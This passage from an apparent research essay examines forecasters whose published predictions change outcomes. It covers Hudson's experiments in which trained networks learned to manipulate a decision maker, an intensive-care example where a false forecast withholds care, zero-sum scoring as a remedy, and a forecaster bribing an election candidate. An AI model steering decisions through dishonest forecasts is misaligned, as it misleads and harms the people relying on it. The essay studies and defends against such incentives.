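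| Compares candidate forecasts | Not required | Not required, because training did | Can do so in writing | Yes, in code |
| Selects by score, counting its influence | Not required | Not required, because training did | Depends on training and instructions | Yes, in code |
| Has the score as its goal | Not required | Not required | Unknown | The program does, the predictor need not |
| Forecast in the example | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.80 or something else | 0.80 |
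| Basis for that forecast | Calculation | Calculation, and similar behaviour in toy networks | Conjecture | Calculation |

The network trained on past data prints 0.70 because 70 per cent of the old campaigns succeeded. This forecast is correct because the old success rate happens to equal the fixed point. If only 60 per cent of the old campaigns had succeeded, and readers reacted to forecasts as before, the network would print 0.60 and 67.5 per cent of new campaigns would succeed. Maximising a score would put the forecast above the true probability here, not below it, so it isn't the cause of this error. The calculation assumes that the network treats new campaigns like old ones, which training on past data doesn't guarantee.

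The same network reaches 0.80 only if its training on live scores rewards influence, as a policy gradient does. With stop-gradient updates, it settles at 0.70. It doesn't need a separate estimate of the true probability in either case.

A language model that reasons first could satisfy all five assumptions, but its design doesn't ensure that it will. It might have learned that people back projects they expect to succeed, and still report its honest estimate because it was instructed to. If it maximises its score, its forecast depends on how accurately it estimates the forecast's effect on readers. Suppose it estimates that raising the forecast by ten points raises the probability of success by one point, when the actual increase is two and a half points. The forecast with the highest estimated score is then 0.725.

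The search program runs its predictor on every whole percentage from 0 to 100, calculates the scores and prints 80. But if the predictor returns 70 for all 101 percentages, the program prints 70, because that is the best report for an event with a fixed 70% probability. The search steers the outcome only if the predictor accounts for how readers react to the published number.

### The best forecast and how a system finds it

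An optimality theorem identifies the output with the highest score. A system can produce that output because it compares forecasts, because it imitates another system that compared them, or because training gradually raised its score. A network trained on live outcomes can therefore learn to report 0.80 without planning.

Some of the results don't require the best output. Oesterheld and colleagues' limit on inaccuracy applies to any report that no small change would improve, and gradient training on live scores settles at such reports. The bank-run forecast that drifted down to about 3 per cent under a policy gradient was not the best report, but its error still fits the formula. To prefer a more extreme fixed point, however, such as 90 per cent over 60, a system or its training has to compare forecasts that are far apart, and small gradient steps only compare neighbouring ones.

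Planning matters when a model has to find a high-scoring forecast that training never rewarded. A network trained on live scores needs thousands of campaigns to learn to print 0.80, but a model that can work out how contributors will react could print it for the first campaign it sees. If the website stopped showing forecasts to contributors, 0.70 would then score better than 0.80. The trained network would keep printing 0.80 until developers retrained it, whereas a model that plans for its score would switch to 0.70 as soon as it learned of the change.

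A network trained on many websites, with each audience described in the input, could learn how much to exaggerate for each kind of audience and produce the right number in one pass, which would be amortised planning. This test would distinguish such a network from a model that works out the reactions afresh only if the audience were unlike any in training.

### Networks that learned to manipulate a decision

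Hudson tested what happens when training rewards a forecaster for influencing decisions. In these experiments, a decision maker asks the forecaster what would follow from each possible action, then chooses one. The forecaster can still influence the choice through these conditional forecasts.

Hudson illustrates this with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70 per cent, because the patient then gets no extra care and any forecast closer to 90 per cent would trigger it.

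Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't solve the problem. The forecaster can honestly report a patient's risk without extra care as 90 per cent and claim that extra care would raise it. The unit then withholds the care, so nobody discovers that the second forecast was false. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster expects a score of 0.91, compared with 0.84 if the patient gets the care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single forecaster and a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, a decision maker can't be sure of always taking the action they prefer.

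Hudson's toy version has eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables that describe the situation. A neural network with random weights supplies the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences is more likely to choose actions whose predicted outcomes it values. Hudson trained another network to predict the outcomes under the logarithmic penalty, and the gradient included the effect of the predictions on the decision.

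Without any countermeasure, the network became manipulative. Hudson measured accuracy both with actions weighted by how likely the decision maker was to choose them and with all eight actions weighted equally. The network did better on the first measure than any network trained with a countermeasure. On the second, its accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, at which point the decision maker's results stopped improving.

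The manipulation reinforced itself. When the network was badly wrong about an action, it scored better if the decision maker avoided that action, so training pushed it to make the action look bad. Training also discouraged corrections that would have made the action more attractive.

These networks correspond to the second system in the table. Training rewarded influence directly, so they didn't need to search over forecasts or know anything about decision makers. The experiment therefore doesn't test the four routes by which Hudson thinks steering could arise without a gradient that rewards influence. Hudson also tried training the network on historical data first, and the results changed little. Learning to predict honestly apparently gave no lasting protection once training rewarded influence.

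### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy is to pay each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − average of s(pⱼ, q) over all j ≠ i,

where s is an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule. The payments add up to zero. If a forecaster makes the outcome easier to predict, its rivals' scores rise too, and the gain cancels out. Making the world harder to predict doesn't help either, for the same reason.

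The crowdfunding example shows the cancellation. The website publishes the first forecast, p, and shows it to a second forecaster, whose report, r, stays hidden until the campaign ends. Under the quadratic rule, both forecasters suffer the same loss from uncertainty about the campaign, so the first one's payment is

(r − f(p))² − (p − f(p))².

If the first forecaster publishes 0.80, the second reports 0.725 and the first loses 0.0056. If the first publishes its honest forecast of 0.70, the second also reports 0.70 and neither gains or loses, so the honest forecast is now the best one.

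In the bank run case, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all score zero, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer any of them. Hudson's longer account, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, calls this a second-best solution because it does nothing to make the forecaster choose the fixed point that is best for people.

Boeken and colleagues avoid the need for a rival by scoring only an estimate of the misreporting loss. If two campaigns get the same forecast p and have the same true probability q, and their outcomes y₁ and y₂ are independent, then the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)² on average. Penalizing the forecaster by this amount would also make 0.70 the best report, but the website needs comparable pairs of campaigns.

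Hudson's main theorem concerns decisions. Suppose action A has a 50 per cent chance of a good result and action B a 25 per cent chance. If a single forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule reports honestly, the decision maker picks A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance, the decision maker picks B and the expected score rises to −0.56.

Suppose two forecasters compete, and the decision maker judges each action by the more favourable of their two forecasts. If one forecaster understates A's prospects and the other reports the true 50 per cent, the decision maker picks A, and the honest forecaster gains 0.22 while the other loses the same amount. If both understate A's prospects, either can gain 0.22 by reporting honestly instead. Overstating an action's prospects also fails, because a rival can win by reporting honestly on the action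 that the decision maker chooses.

The theorem generalises this to any number of actions and outcomes. With at least two forecasters who all know the true probabilities, every equilibrium leads to the decision maker's preferred action, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Such incentives for honest forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

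### Whether the remedy depends on the architecture

The theorem concerns payments and equilibria, so it applies in principle to any kind of forecaster. For a network trained by gradient descent, the effect on the weights can be worked out directly. Let a fixed copy of the network act as the rival, with a report of r. The average update to the published forecast is then proportional to

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(g(p) − g(r)).

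The first part moves the forecast towards the truth, and the second rewards influence. An exact copy makes the same report, so g(p) − g(r) is zero and only the stop-gradient update remains. The model doesn't need to plan or understand the competition for this to happen.

Hudson's experiments support this. In one version, the network competed against an exact copy of itself. In another, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two different predictions. The network did not become manipulative in either version. In both, the two measures of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving, and the advantage over training without a countermeasure was statistically significant. Hudson presents the accuracy results as curves, which show the direction of the effects more clearly than their size.

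A second experiment began with networks that were already manipulative. Competing against an exact copy had about the same effect as removing the gradient through the decision, as the formula predicts. The dropout version removed the manipulation faster and reached higher accuracy. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the gradient but not over the exact copy. Hudson suggests that small disagreements helped because the more accurate prediction gained if the decision maker chose an action the other had got wrong.

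The formula also shows why the forecasters need similar beliefs. A rival with no information that always reports 0.5 has g(r) = 0 under the quadratic rule, so the full reward for influence returns and the best report is again 0.80. Hudson looked for a rule that would work when forecasters have different private information, and now doubts that one exists. The decision maker's choice of action reveals something about the other forecasts, and each forecaster has to take that into account.

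Using copies of one model solves this for a network in training, because the developers treat the copy as fixed. A model that reasons about its situation may not treat its copy that way. Hudson's argument holds only if the model follows causal decision theory, counting only what its own report causes. If it assumes that its copy will always give the same forecast it does, it expects a score of zero for every forecast and has no reason to be accurate. Models that reason about their situation might also learn to cooperate over repeated rounds.

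Another problem, raised by a commenter on Hudson's post, is that a forecaster that can act in the world could bribe the favourite in an election to drop out, then bet on the other candidate. Zero-sum scoring would reward this, because the rival forecaster's prediction would now be wrong. Hudson answers that, by default, a predictive model can only make predictions. This is true of a network that only outputs a number, but not of a language model that can send messages or use other tools.

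### Competence and world models

The table treats planning and knowledge of f as things a forecaster may lack. One objection is that a capable enough system must have them, however its developers built it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that supports part of this objection. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The environment has a fixed probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action. They show that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

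√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 0.7 and an agent that does at least 90 per cent as well as the best, the limit is about 0.10 with 50 sub-goals and 0.01 with 5,000. The limit doesn't depend on the architecture or the training method.

The proof uses choices between two goals. Suppose the agent will repeat an action 100 times and must first commit to getting either at most k successes or more than k. A competent agent commits to the likelier goal, so if the action succeeds 70 per cent of the time, its choice switches near k = 70. An agent that makes such choices well must have a policy that contains information about the action's probability of success.

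Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, even though its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model in their sense.

A feedforward forecaster that maximises its score is closer to this case. Its report is its only action, the outcome follows, and f gives the probability of success after each possible report. An observer can't recover f from a report of 0.80. The report may overstate the chances of a campaign that readers can influence, or it may be accurate for one that has an 80 per cent chance whatever the website publishes. The main theorem also requires an agent that can be given many different goals, but the forecaster has only one task.

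A language model that can carry out long plans in many domains is more like the agents in the main theorem. The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. Extending the proof to agents that choose randomly matters because language models usually sample their words. For these agents, the proof requires δ below one half, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than in the original theorem.

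Real agents will fail at some goals, so Richens and colleagues also tested a case that breaks their assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agent failed completely at some goals of every length they tried. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem therefore supports one of the five assumptions, that a broadly capable system knows how the world responds to its actions. For a published forecast, the system would have to know how readers respond to it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. They also don't show that a system with such a model would adopt forecasting scores as its goal. But a good world model makes it easier to plan for a high score, because a search can use the model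 to pursue any well-defined objective.

Hudson thinks that step is likely. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* argues that a system with beliefs and no goals is fine in principle, but that nobody knows how to build one, and that any process that selects useful predictors might also select agents that imitate them. In a separate exchange of comments, Hudson finds it somewhat more plausible that training would produce a mesa-optimiser for the training objective than a model that has simply learned that people avoid an action if the model predicts disaster. Neither the zero-sum theorem nor the toy experiments test these judgements about what training will produce. Hudson accepts that experiments on current models can reveal only a limited amount about more agent-like ones.

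### Language models whose forecasts affect outcomes

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which a language model's forecasts could change the events that determined its score. The third column of the table is therefore based on conjecture.

The closest experiment is in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which compares five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards for reinforcement learning. The questions covered news events in fields such as politics and science, with forecast horizons of 7 to 90 days. The events had already happened, so the forecasts couldn't influence them. In theory, a model maximises its expected reward under each of the five rules by reporting its true beliefs. But the rules produced different forecasters from the same model, data and amount of training. An optimality theorem may therefore be a poor guide to what a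 language model learns in limited training, even when its forecasts can't influence the outcomes.

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "performative", but for a different problem: bias in models trained on model-generated text. A model's output can affect later training in such a loop, but this doesn't show whether a model would choose a forecast for its effect on an event.

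A direct test could replace the real audience with a program that draws the outcome with probability f(p) after the model reports p. Researchers could first give the model f and the quadratic rule and tell it to maximise its score, to see whether it can work out 0.80. They could then give it the same information but ask only for a forecast, to see whether it pursues the score without being told to. Finally, they could replace the formula with a description of the contributors, so that the model would have to work out the readers' reactions itself.
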